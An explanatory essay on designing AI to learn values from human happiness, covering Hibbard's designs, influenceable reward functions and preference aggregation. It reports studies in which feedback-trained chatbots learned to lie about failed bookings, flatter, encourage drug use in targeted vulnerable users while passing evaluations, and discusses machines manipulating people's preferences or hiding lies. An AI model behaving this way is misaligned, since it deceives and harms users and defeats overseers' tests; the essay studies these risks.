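| Selecting who exists | Average rises | Average rises | Average can rise | Average can rise |

The assistant could easily flatter Martin by telling him that the galleries fail to recognise his talent. He would feel better and think more highly of his life. But he wanted to paint well, not just to believe that he did, and the flattery would give him less reason to practise.

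The assistant could lower his expectations without lying, by repeatedly mentioning how few painters ever sell anything. Momentary happiness depends on surprise, so one small sale would then delight him. He may also come to want less, stop approaching galleries, and so have everything he wants. Whether this satisfies his preferences depends on whether we use the ones he had before the change or the ones he has after it.

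A drug that kept a man euphoric all day would score highest on momentary happiness. Aiming at life satisfaction gives some protection, because he might still say in a clear moment that he was wasting his life. A drug that also made him judge his life generously would remove that protection. But designers can't simply forbid drugs, because an antidepressant that lets a depressed man paint again may serve all four kinds of happiness.

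Brain stimulation could in principle be more precise, giving Martin pleasure, a high opinion of his life and a settled wish for more stimulation. Hibbard illustrated his own error with a picture of a machine that helps a person, then operates on their brain so that the reward keeps coming whether or not the machine helps. Of the four kinds of happiness, only flourishing clearly rules this out, because it depends partly on what Martin does and whom he knows. As with the experience machine, no one could tell from his feelings what is missing.

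A machine could also raise average happiness by influencing who is born, without altering anyone's mind. Temperament is partly inherited, so the machine might encourage cheerful couples to have children and discourage gloomy ones. The average would rise on any of the four measures, including flourishing if the machine favoured people who flourish easily. A designer therefore needs a rule about whose happiness counts, because choosing a better kind of happiness wouldn't prevent this.

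### Hibbard's repair

By the time of his note, Hibbard had a replacement design, which he set out in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) and developed further in the 2015 book. It has two machines, one that only learns and one that acts:

1. The first machine observes people for a period set by its designers and takes no actions itself. Separate AI systems of roughly human ability, which Hibbard calls surrogates, talk with people instead. Each surrogate talks to one person and not to other surrogates, so none of them learns how a whole society works.
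2. From these observations, the first machine learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person.
3. The second machine uses this model to predict the futures that its possible actions would lead to.
4. It lets each model person explore the sights and sounds of a predicted future and rate it from 0 to 1.
5. It averages the ratings, giving extra weight to increases in low ones, and chooses the actions that lead to the best futures. Distant futures count for nearly as much as near ones.

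In the second step, the machine chooses the program with the highest value of

probability of the observations, given the program × 4^−(length in bits)

Adding a bit to the model's length is worthwhile only if it makes the observations at least four times as probable. Hibbard proved that the first machine would report its model accurately. The observations are already complete when it chooses the model, so it can't improve its score by influencing them.

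The repair itself is in the fourth step. Hibbard first considered this rule:

value of a future = average rating by people *as they would be in that future*

He rejected it because the machine could raise the value by changing the people who give the ratings. His repaired rule is

value of a future = average of f(rating by people *as they are now*)

where f rises more and more slowly, which gives the extra weight to low ratings. Suppose the machine could operate on Martin so that everything delighted him. The altered Martin would rate his life at 1.0, but the present Martin, shown this future, rates it at 0.1. A year of painting lessons would get 0.7 from the later Martin and 0.8 from the present one. The first rule favours the operation and the repaired rule favours the lessons. A better operation would not help the machine, because the altered Martin's opinion no longer counts.

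The designers also list the people whose ratings count. New people are not on the list, so the machine cannot raise its score by creating people who are easy to please. Anyone who has died counts as 0, as in Hibbard's earlier design. Children's ratings come from models of their parents or guardians.

This largely solves the problem in Hibbard's note, but the machine now maximises people's present judgements about the future, and happiness matters only as far as they care about it. A modelled person can give a future a low rating because it is unjust or rests on a lie, even if everyone in it is happy. Hibbard began with happiness partly because a machine could read it from people's faces, whereas the new design needs a detailed model of each person's opinions.

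The first step also requires many safe AI systems of human-level ability to exist before the safe machine does. These surrogates would talk to people throughout the learning period, so "people as they are now" would include any effect the surrogates had already had on them.

Hibbard did not prove that the second machine would avoid all unintended behaviour, and he called the design "intrusive and manipulative". But he argued that it would not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value. This argument is reassuring only if the machine's predictions and models of people are accurate.

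### Education and mistaken models

Education changes what people value, often for the better, so a rule against manipulation should leave room for it. The repaired rule allows it when people already want the change. Suppose a woman signs up for a music course because she hopes to learn to love string quartets, which bore her now. The machine shows her a future in which she loves them, and because she rates that future highly, it helps her.

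A man brought up to despise his neighbours' religion is a harder case. Travel and a few friendships might change his mind, and afterwards he would be grateful. But he now finds the idea of those friendships disgusting, so he rates that future near 0. The machine won't help bring it about, and may act to prevent it. The same thing can happen to children if their parents answer for them. A girl's parents may still hold the prejudices she would outgrow when they rate the future in which she outgrows them.

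Hibbard's remedy was to have the machine relearn people's values periodically. In 2012 he worried that this carried its own risks, but by 2015 he had decided that a machine serving outdated values was the bigger risk. He asked whether anyone would want today's world run on the prejudices of past centuries. With relearning, the man's new opinions will count if he changes his mind on his own, but the machine still has no reason to help him change it.

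Relearning also lets the machine's side effects accumulate. If its actions happen to make people a little more passive each year, it will learn the next year's values from those more passive people. The machine would not be aiming for this as long as its plans ignored the relearning. If its plans did account for relearning, it would have a reason to keep people as they are, because people with new values would redirect it away from its current goals.

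Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* proposes that machines learn human preferences from behaviour. In an article on the book, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) called it "an interesting question" how current people would value futures in which their values have changed. The effects of his own design depend heavily on the answer. It would leave plenty of room for education if most people would welcome becoming wiser in ways they can't yet imagine, but it would hold people back if most dislike the thought of disagreeing with their present selves.

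Mistakes in the models of people are a separate problem. Hibbard acknowledges that having the model people look at a future without living in it is less accurate. They also see only a short stretch of it at a time. Suppose the present Martin explores a future in which his assistant has spent ten years telling him comforting lies about his paintings. He sees a cheerful man at an easel and rates this future 0.9. He would object to the lies if he knew about them, but he sees no sign of them in the studio.

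The machine would not arrange a tour to mislead people, because its design fixes how it shows them futures. But it searches for the futures with the highest ratings, and these will tend to include some whose faults are hard to see. Hibbard expected averaging over many people to smooth out inconsistencies in individual ratings. This works for random errors, but not if most people would make the same mistake about the man at the easel.

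### Whose judgement should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same difficulty in general. In its framework, the reward for an action depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change that state, so it is unclear which state should determine the score.

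In one example, a machine can either show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone, which scores 0. Bob hates the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. The total returns to 0 at the second showing and becomes positive at the third. A machine that scores each moment by Bob's opinion at that moment, and plans more than two steps ahead, will convert him.

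Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for a simple class of cases with one permanent change. If the best average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change. This counts against Hibbard's preference for long planning, because the further ahead a machine plans, the less a few bad weeks matter against decades of easy satisfaction. Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable solution either. A recommender system that plans this way may choose clickbait because it doesn't account for users losing trust later.

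Several of the eight rules that they compared differ in whose judgement counts:

| Who judges the machine's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The machine converts Bob, and his earlier objections don't count at all |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the machine keeps him that way |
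| The person as they would have become without the machine | The machine gives up on helping people become better than that, and may still influence them badly |
| Every version of the person that could result | The machine often has to do nothing |

Hibbard's original proposal resembles the first rule, and his repair is closest to the third. The third rule can go wrong in two ways, one of which is lock-in. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the machine learns his values, it will keep showing them to him, and will convince him again if he stops believing them. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining the machine may not help, because Bob will repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

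The other failure is that the third rule can still lead a machine to change people. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. A machine that follows his initial wishes encourages him until he becomes one. He then dislikes the life, scoring it −10 at every step, but the machine keeps encouraging him. Hibbard's periodic relearning would probably rescue Derek, who would ask to stop because he is unhappy, but not Bob, who is content as a conspiracy theorist.

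The last rule in the table allows the machine to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no machine. This protects Bob, and it protects Martin from the operation. But it also stops the machine from helping the man who despises his neighbours, because one version of him objects. Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious, and noted that influence is the main purpose of some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Designers therefore still have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, and Bob's own views don't settle his case because both versions of him would be equally sure they were right.

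### Evidence from chatbots

No machine has operated on people to raise its reward, but chatbots trained on users' approval have learned to flatter and deceive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, began with a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 opening prompts of four kinds:

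- In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.
- When a flight booking failed, it learned to claim that it had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would do it.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

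Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating the others properly. An average over all users would hide this almost completely, and tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

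The obvious precautions did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's test scores but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. After the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to put people off travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so a chatbot that talks about making people happier may still be pursuing their approval.

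The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. The researchers themselves call the feedback behind the smoking advice unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful step were made to enjoy it. The chatbots were also small by current standards, though the results held for models of up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study makes it more likely that feedback from real users would have similar, though perhaps less extreme, effects.

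Most of these behaviours exploited weaknesses that the users already had. Only the nudges towards harmful actions come close to Hibbard's error, since they changed what users did so that the users would give better feedback later. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which could reward more gradual influence. The training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much, so the experiment is weak evidence about machines that can plan for years.

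Something similar happened with real users after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in comparison tests liked it, and the company released it.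 OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of the changes, so the thumbs ratings probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A thumbs-up is a judgement about a reply, which isn't the same as happiness, even momentary happiness. An angry man may approve of a reply that makes him angrier. A traveller whose booking doesn't exist approves of the reply until he reaches the airport. Someone who gets unwelcome advice may give it a thumbs-down and be glad of it a year later. Checking on people later would catch some of these errors, such as the traveller's, but it would not reveal what was wrong with Martin's contentment if nobody ever told him the truth about his paintings.

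Research on personal advice shows that people can approve of replies that are bad for them and those around them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions, not later happiness, so nobody knows whether these people ended up less happy. Some of the harm would fall on the other person in the conflict, whose feelings the chatbot never observes.

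A machine might also change people without flattering or deceiving them. Martin's assistant could openly advise him to stop caring about galleries. He would know that it was trying to change his mind, but he might not know that it chose this advice because his ambition was harder to satisfy.

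## Values that do not strongly motivate everyone

Some people in Martin's position would be furious to learn how their assistant had chosen its advice, and others would hardly care. If asked, both groups might agree that an assistant should be honest with people. But a machine that learns from happiness would get strong evidence of wrongdoing from the furious people and very little from the others.

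An objection to happiness as a learning target starts from this difference. It would apply even to a machine that measured happiness perfectly, understood what happiness is and never tampered with anyone's mind:

1. A happiness signal registers a value only as far as fulfilling or violating it changes how people feel.
2. Some important values, such as truth, justice for strangers and concern for future people, strongly affect the feelings of only some people.
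3. So a machine trained on the signal will give these values less weight than they deserve.

Such values are unshared in a particular sense. Many people hold them to be important, but they strongly motivate only some.

### What the signal leaves out

The claim about the signal is close to a definition, but it is easy to infer too much from it, because a wrong can change its victims' feelings as well as bystanders'. Dana's mood may depend more on football than on a famine, but the starving are miserable whatever Dana feels, and a machine that observes them will get a very strong signal.

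Hibbard gave a similar example in 2008. Some corporations do things that their stockholders would be horrified to see in their own lives, such as running mines that poison nearby indigenous people. The stockholders rarely see those places, so their happiness doesn't suffer. A machine trained only on the stockholders' happiness would learn that the mines were acceptable. Hibbard's machine would also learn from the villagers' happiness, and would probably treat them better than most stockholders do.

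The objection is stronger when the victims don't feel the wrong. A solicitor may keep a legacy that a widow never knew she had been left. Workers who have always earned half as much as the people across the river may be content with their wages. People who don't exist yet feel nothing. Designers could have the machine count the happiness it predicts for future people, but Hibbard's later design counts only the people on its designers' list. Hibbard suggested that those on the list could later admit newcomers by consensus. Until then, someone who will be born in 2150 counts only as far as people alive today care about them. Animals do have feelings, but they may not be on the list either.

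### What "important" has to mean

The argument that a machine that learns values from human happiness would underweight some important ones needs a standard of importance that isn't defined by people's feelings. If "important" means that a value strongly motivates most people, the argument contradicts itself, because its examples are values that don't. If it means that respecting the value makes people happier in the end, a machine with good enough predictions would learn the value from happiness and give it the right weight.

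Some things may matter regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Many philosophers believe this about justice. A designer who believes that only happiness matters will disagree, and that disagreement is a very old one in ethics.

"Human values" could also mean what people judge important when they think about it. This meaning is harder for a defender of the happiness proposal to dismiss, because the machine's designers meant it to learn human values. If 80 people in 100 would say, after some thought, that it is wrong to cheat a widow who will never find out, their judgement is a fact about human values. A machine that learned only from their moods would miss that fact, whereas a method such as coherent extrapolated volition is at least designed to find it.

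A defender of happiness as the learning target might answer that people who feel weakly about a value hold it weakly. People endorse truth and justice partly because it sounds good, and their moods may be better evidence of what they value than what they say. Some values also ought to get little weight because few people hold them. If dancing on Sundays distresses ten people in a town of a hundred, the other ninety should probably still dance.

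That works well for the dancing, because the ninety neither feel the value nor endorse it. It works less well for the widow, because most people think cheating her is wrong and many would give up something to prevent it, so a machine that ignores her case ignores the majority's opinion. A happiness signal also doesn't always favor the dancers. If each of the ten loses 3 points and each of the ninety gains 0.2, the losses total 30 and the gains 18, so the machine would stop the dance. It gives weight to whatever people feel strongly about, including things most of them think are nobody's business.

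### Sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen drew a distinction that helps explain which values a happiness signal will miss. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he criticised the assumption that people act only in their own interest. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he saw the economist Francis Edgeworth as a clear exponent of that assumption, and replied that personal welfare may be just one of several considerations behind a choice.

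Sen distinguishes two ways in which other people's situation can matter to someone. If a man feels ill when he learns that a government tortures prisoners, Sen calls his concern sympathy. If he feels no worse off but thinks the torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, Sen calls it commitment. The philosophers Peter and Schmid describe commitment as motivation that has nothing to do with the person's own welfare, however broadly defined.

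A happiness signal can detect sympathy, but it cannot directly detect commitment. A woman might give a tenth of her salary to a charity that defends prisoners abroad because she thinks she should, and seldom think about it between payments. If the charity collapsed without her knowing, her face, voice and life satisfaction would not change, even though she would be dismayed to find out.

Sen complained that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe the person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes him as saying that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". A designer who uses a happiness score to represent all of a person's values makes much the same mistake, but starts from feelings instead of choices.

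Even sympathy is not reliably reflected in the happiness signal. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, points out that Sen's definition relates one person's welfare to another's, and so requires knowledge of the other's welfare. Someone who cheers up because they wrongly believe a friend is happy does not sympathise in Sen's sense, although they feel exactly as they would if the belief were true.

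A machine that learns from feelings can't distinguish solving a problem from making someone feel better about it. If a man lies awake worrying about a famine, the machine could help him sleep by getting food to the region or by showing him encouraging reports, and the reports would cost less. Counting the happiness of the starving gives the machine a reason to send the food, but still no reason to tell him truthfully whether it arrived.

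Peacock also separates feeling sympathy from acting on it. Someone who acts from sympathy can expect to gain p × W in welfare, where W is how much better they will feel if the other person benefits, and p is the probability of that benefit. People have to know about the benefit to feel better, so p should include the chance that they hear of it. Suppose a man would feel 3 points better on learning that his donation had saved a child, but has only a 1 in 20 chance of both saving the child and hearing about it. His expected gain is 0.15 points, which is less than he might get from a good dinner. A committed donor may also care about the chance of saving the child, but the commitment doesn't depend on the chance of hearing about it.

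People often feel good about doing what they think is right, so their happiness reflects their commitments to some extent. Peacock's analysis supports this, since a choice counts as commitment because of the reason behind it, even if the person ends up happier. But happiness is a bad guide to how much the person cares. A complacent man may feel good for a week after giving £5, while a scrupulous one gives away a third of his income and worries that it is too little. A machine trained on their happiness would learn that giving matters more to the complacent man.

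### Judging without being moved

Perhaps a value that doesn't motivate someone at all isn't really theirs. Philosophers have long debated the closely related claim that anyone who sincerely judges an action right must have at least some motivation to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), internalists accept this claim, while externalists hold that judgement and motivation usually occur together but don't have to. Much of the debate is about the amoralist, an apparently rational person who seems to make moral judgements but is completely indifferent to them.

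Internalists say that the amoralist is insincere or doesn't understand moral words. For example, a criminal who wants a lighter sentence may tell the judge he knows what he did was "wrong", but mean only that other people call it wrong. Internalists also have a simple explanation of why motives tend to follow judgements. If a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, people expect her to stop protesting.

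Externalists point to people who seem to hold sincere moral beliefs without being motivated by them. One example is an aid worker who, after twenty years of helping the sick and poor, decides she has done enough and loses the motivation to continue, but still believes she ought to. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists also cite everyday examples of amoralism. The philosopher Adina Roskies cites patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients reason normally about moral questions and give ordinary answers, but they don't reliably act on those answers and lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli. Critics reply that the patients may lack genuine moral concepts or may have some motivation.

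The objection to a happiness target requires only that moral motivation can be weak, so it doesn't depend on amoralists existing. Internalists today accept this, and also that other desires can outweigh moral motivation. If Dana feels a slight pull towards the donation page before she turns back to the football, that is enough motivation to satisfy any of them. The dispute is also about what moves people to act, which isn't the same as what changes how they feel. Someone can, for example, keep a dull promise without hesitation and feel neither better nor worse for it.

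Internalism does matter for counting how many people hold a value. If people don't sincerely hold a value that never motivates them, surveys will overstate support for truth and justice, and the defender has some basis for suspecting that people merely say they care about them. A communal version of internalism is less strict, counting a belief as moral as long as beliefs with the same content motivate people in the believer's community. On that view, if ten people in a town care passionately about truth and ninety agree without much feeling, all hundred might sincerely hold the value, but perhaps only as long as the ten keep caring.

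### Ninety people and ten truth-lovers

Suppose a town has 100 people, all at the neutral point of a happiness scale, and ten of them care strongly about the truth. A machine is choosing whether to tell everyone a comforting falsehood about the town's history. If it does, the other ninety will each feel 0.2 points better, and they won't mind much if they learn the story is false. The ten will each lose 1 point if they find out, but if they never do, they will enjoy the story like everyone else.

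| | Gains and losses count equally | Losses count double |
|---|---|---|
| The truth-lovers find out | 18 − 10 = +8 | 18 − 20 = −2 |
| They never find out | +20 | +20 |

If the people who love truth find out, they lose less happiness than the others gain in total, so simple addition favors the others. Counting losses double, a crude form of Hibbard's extra weight on unhappiness, reverses the result, as would any weight above 1.8.

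Under any fixed weight, a large enough majority can still outweigh the minority. With nine truth-lovers instead of ten, the score under double counting is 18.2 − 18 = +0.2, so the machine tells the lie. The result also depends on how happy people are to begin with, because Hibbard gave extra weight to unhappiness, not to every loss of happiness. If everyone in the town began at 8 out of 10, the truth-lovers would fall to 7 and still be fairly happy, so his rule would do little for them.

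If the truth-lovers never find out, no weight can help them, because there is no loss to multiply. Extra weight even makes concealment more valuable. Hiding the lie from them raises the score by 12 points under equal counting, from 8 to 20, and by 22 under double counting, from −2 to 20. Nor does the machine have to be confident that it can hide the lie. If there is a 90% chance that they find out, the expected score under double counting is

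0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 20 = +0.2

so the machine would tell the lie even though it would probably come out.

A defender can reply that the example leaves out later effects. A town that catches the machine in one lie will doubt everything else it says. Suppose this loss of trust lowers each of the 100 people's scores by 3 points. Under equal counting, a discovered lie then scores 8 − 300 = −292, and telling it is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 6%. A machine that looks far ahead, as Hibbard wanted, would therefore tell the truth in most cases. Justice may work in a similar way. People who live under honest courts can trade, travel and argue without much fear, even if they never think about justice.

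This is a good reply, and it suggests that a happiness signal would support a lot of ordinary honesty. But it doesn't cover lies that are very unlikely to be discovered, and a more capable machine could probably hide more of them. The truth-lovers would add that it gives the wrong reason for honesty, since they object to the lie itself, whether or not anyone finds out.

Hibbard's later design partly addresses them. Hibbard first considered a version in which a model of each person rates that person's own recent experience, which leaves out anything the person never learned about. In the repaired version, a modelled stockholder exploring the future could visit the mining villages and rate that future lower, even though the real stockholder would never have gone there. This helps with commitment in particular, because the rating need not reflect anyone's mood.

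It helps less with the lie, which may be as hard for a visitor to spot as the lies about Martin's paintings. The truth-lovers could also still be outvoted. Hibbard regards limiting every rating to between 0 and 1 as a fair way to settle disagreements, but if the lie raises ninety ratings by 0.02 and lowers ten by 0.1, the total still goes up by 0.8. He acknowledges that trusting everyone's collective judgement has risks, and points out that slavery persisted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established a democracy.

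### How much people differ

The objection also rests on the factual claim that people who agree about what matters can differ greatly in how strongly it affects them. The evidence for the agreement is good. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz and others have compared how people in many countries order ten broad values. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually rank near the top, and power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom.

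Benevolence means concern for the people one deals with often, while universalism includes concern for the welfare of all people and for nature. People in most places therefore tend to say that justice for strangers is important. But these rankings are averages, and people within a country can have very different priorities. The rankings are also based on what people say is important, so someone might rank universalism first and still do little to act on it.

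People differ in how much empathy they report. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018) reports questionnaire scores from 46,861 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. The questionnaire has 40 scored questions about recognising and responding to other people's states of mind, each worth up to two points. The average score was 46.4 out of 80, with a standard deviation of 13.7. Since the scores followed a normal distribution, about one person in six scored below 33 and another one in six scored above 60. Women averaged 50.4 and men 41.9, but a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about a third of the time.

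The participants rated themselves and were mainly of European ancestry, so the exact figures may not hold for other groups. The questionnaire also combines recognising what others feel with responding to it. A separate test, in which people identify states of mind from photographs of eyes, correlates with the questionnaire at only about 0.1. Someone may therefore be good at reading distress without being much moved by it.

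The study also addresses only part of the objection, because empathy mostly contributes to sympathy. A man who scores 25 on the empathy questionnaire might still be strongly committed to fair trials for people he will never meet. The questionnaire doesn't measure how strongly anyone cares about truth or about people born in 2150, so those motives could vary more or less than empathy does.

Some of the variation in empathy is genetic. Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences, and researchers often estimate it by comparing identical and fraternal twins. *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge* reports a meta-analysis that put the heritability of empathy at 35%, with a negligible effect from twins' shared environment. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social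 brain in childhood* gives 59% for parents' ratings of their children's empathy, with a margin of error from 39% to 79%, and 45% for prosocial behaviour. Warrier and colleagues attributed 11% of the variation to the genetic variants they tested, though no single variant reached their threshold for significance.

If these estimates are roughly right, better information alone is unlikely to make everyone equally empathetic. Empathy could still change, though, even if it is heritable. Height is highly heritable, yet whole populations have grown taller as their diets improved.

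Psychopathy is an extreme case, since it typically involves little empathy or remorse. Bromwich notes that externalists use psychopaths as one example because they seem to know what is wrong and not to care. But psychopaths are rare, so they would hardly affect a signal averaged over a whole society. People like Dana matter far more to the objection because there are so many of them.

### How much people have in common

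Hibbard's proposal relies on people being fairly similar. In 2008, he wrote that laws and customs assume, among other things, that people have roughly the same motives, and that tax codes depend on this. He cited the Wason selection test, a logic puzzle that most people fail in its abstract form but solve when it is about a social obligation. He took this as evidence that people have mental processes for noticing when someone is cheating them. If people have such a sense of fairness, a happiness signal would contain plenty of information about justice, at least between people who deal with each other directly. However, Hibbard expected the assumption of common motives to fail once technology allowed people to redesign their own brains.

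*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, August 2026) gives a broader evolutionary account of common values. Heylighen argues that organisms have evolved internal mechanisms that reject harmful actions before natural selection can eliminate the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Evolution kept adding such mechanisms, including more abstract ones that anticipate consequences further ahead, and Heylighen thinks that much of people's sense of fairness, beauty and safety originates in them.

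Natural selection supports the view that people have a lot in common, but it also helps explain why they don't share some values. Heylighen writes that it promotes selfishness, so at the most basic level an organism cares only about its own survival and that of its offspring. If so, one would expect nearly everyone to have strong feelings about pain, hunger, their children and people who cheat them. Feelings about distant strangers, future centuries and truths of no practical use should be weaker and more varied, because ancestors who ignored such things probably left just as many descendants.

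Heylighen also argues that the brain evaluates different aspects of a situation through many partly independent mechanisms and doesn't combine the results into a single score. Conscious reflection has to settle disagreements between the mechanisms. A happiness signal may record only part of this process. A woman who misses a party to keep a promise has decided on reflection that the promise matters more, but her face that evening may mainly show disappointment about the party. Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values from what people write. People write about justice even when it barely affects their mood, so text may preserve some of what a happiness signal loses.

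The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a view from the philosopher David Brink that lies between Hibbard's assumption and the amoralist. Brink suggests that if sympathy is a deep feature of human psychology, most people will reliably have some motivation to be moral, although a few may have none and other motives can outweigh it. That seems to fit the evidence on empathy. It would mean that a happiness signal carries some information about most moral values, but how much depends on how easily a value arouses sympathy. For example, the signal would strongly reflect concern for a child in a well but barely reflect concern about a slightly unfair inheritance law.

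### Teaching people to care

If more people came to care about truth and justice, these values would affect the signal more strongly. Hibbard expected superintelligent minds to help with this. They would be free of xenophobia and, to promote general happiness, would counsel people to resist their own xenophobic urges.

Some evidence suggests that upbringing affects how children respond to others. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children’s Emotion Recognition*, tested 344 seven-year-old twins on recognising emotions in faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, which suggests their shared environment mattered more than their genes. But children can recognise sadness without caring about it, and the twin research on empathy found little effect of the shared environment. Those studies compared ordinary families, so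 a deliberate effort across a whole society might still do more.

Even if education works, a machine rewarded for happiness may have no reason to provide it. The machine does have a reason to educate people out of xenophobia, which makes many people miserable, but its reason to teach them to care about truth is weaker. Suppose that the lie about the town's history is bound to come out, and that the machine can run one course for the townspeople. If it teaches the ninety to care about truth as much as the ten do, the lie will hurt everyone, so the machine will have to drop the lie and the town will stay at 0. If it teaches the ten to stop caring, it can tell the lie and score 20. The machine would choose the second course unless a love of truth brought enough happiness of its own.

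Parents and schools could teach the love of truth themselves, and the machine would learn to give it more weight as more people came to feel it. But the machine may score higher if they fail, which would put it in competition with them.

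## Ways to include values that only some people hold

Designers could change what the machine learns from, so that whether it learns to value truth doesn't depend on how many people love truth strongly. It could learn from people's judgements, or from what they would want after long reflection. Designers could also name other goods alongside happiness, or agree on standards for how each kind of AI system should behave. Each approach can help values that barely affect most people's mood, but somebody still has to decide whom to ask, how to work out what people would want, which goods to name or who negotiates the standards.

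### Asking for judgements

The simplest change is to ask people what they think. The committed donor whose mood would not change if her charity collapsed can still say the collapse would be terrible. Developers could ask people to compare two possible actions and train a reward model on their answers, as they already do with language models.

The wording of the question can greatly affect the answers. If the machine asks the hundred townspeople which story about their history they would enjoy more, ninety will choose the comforting falsehood. If it asks which story it should tell, many of those ninety may choose the truth, because they think lying is wrong even when it doesn't upset them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. If most users say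 yes, that is evidence about what they would enjoy, but little evidence about whether the model should generate such stories.

Developers then have to combine the answers. Standard training assumes that one scale of scores lies behind everybody's comparisons, and that

probability that a beats b = exp(u(a)) ÷ (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

where u(a) is the score of option a and exp is the exponential function. Training looks for the scores that best fit the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this does when the people comparing the options want different things. They proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the scores put the options in the same order as the Borda count. This is a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. In training, it amounts to ranking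 options by the average share of comparisons they win.

Suppose 100 people compare options A and B. Ninety of them would be 1 point better off with A, and the other ten would be 20 points worse off. A wins 90% of the comparisons, so its score comes out about 2.2 higher than B's (the natural logarithm of 90 ÷ 10). But choosing A changes total welfare by

90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110

A comparison records which option somebody prefers but not by how much, so the scores would be the same whether each of the ten lost a tenth of a point or a thousand points.

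Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine this happening to a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority save a little time, but some poorer students don't get the information they need to afford college.

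Adding options can change the result for reasons unrelated to welfare. Suppose the developers add nine options. The ninety rank all nine below both A and B, while the ten put B first, the nine next and A last. A still wins 90% of its comparisons. B beats each of the nine every time and beats A 10% of the time, so it averages 91% and now scores higher than A. The ninety could reverse this by falsely ranking B below the nine new options. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, the Borda count can give people an incentive to misreport their preferences, so a reward model trained this way can too.

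Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank options by average welfare from comparisons alone. Asking people how much they would gain or lose could solve this in principle, but people use rating scales differently, and a machine that follows the largest numbers gives the most influence to the people who report them. The researchers warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

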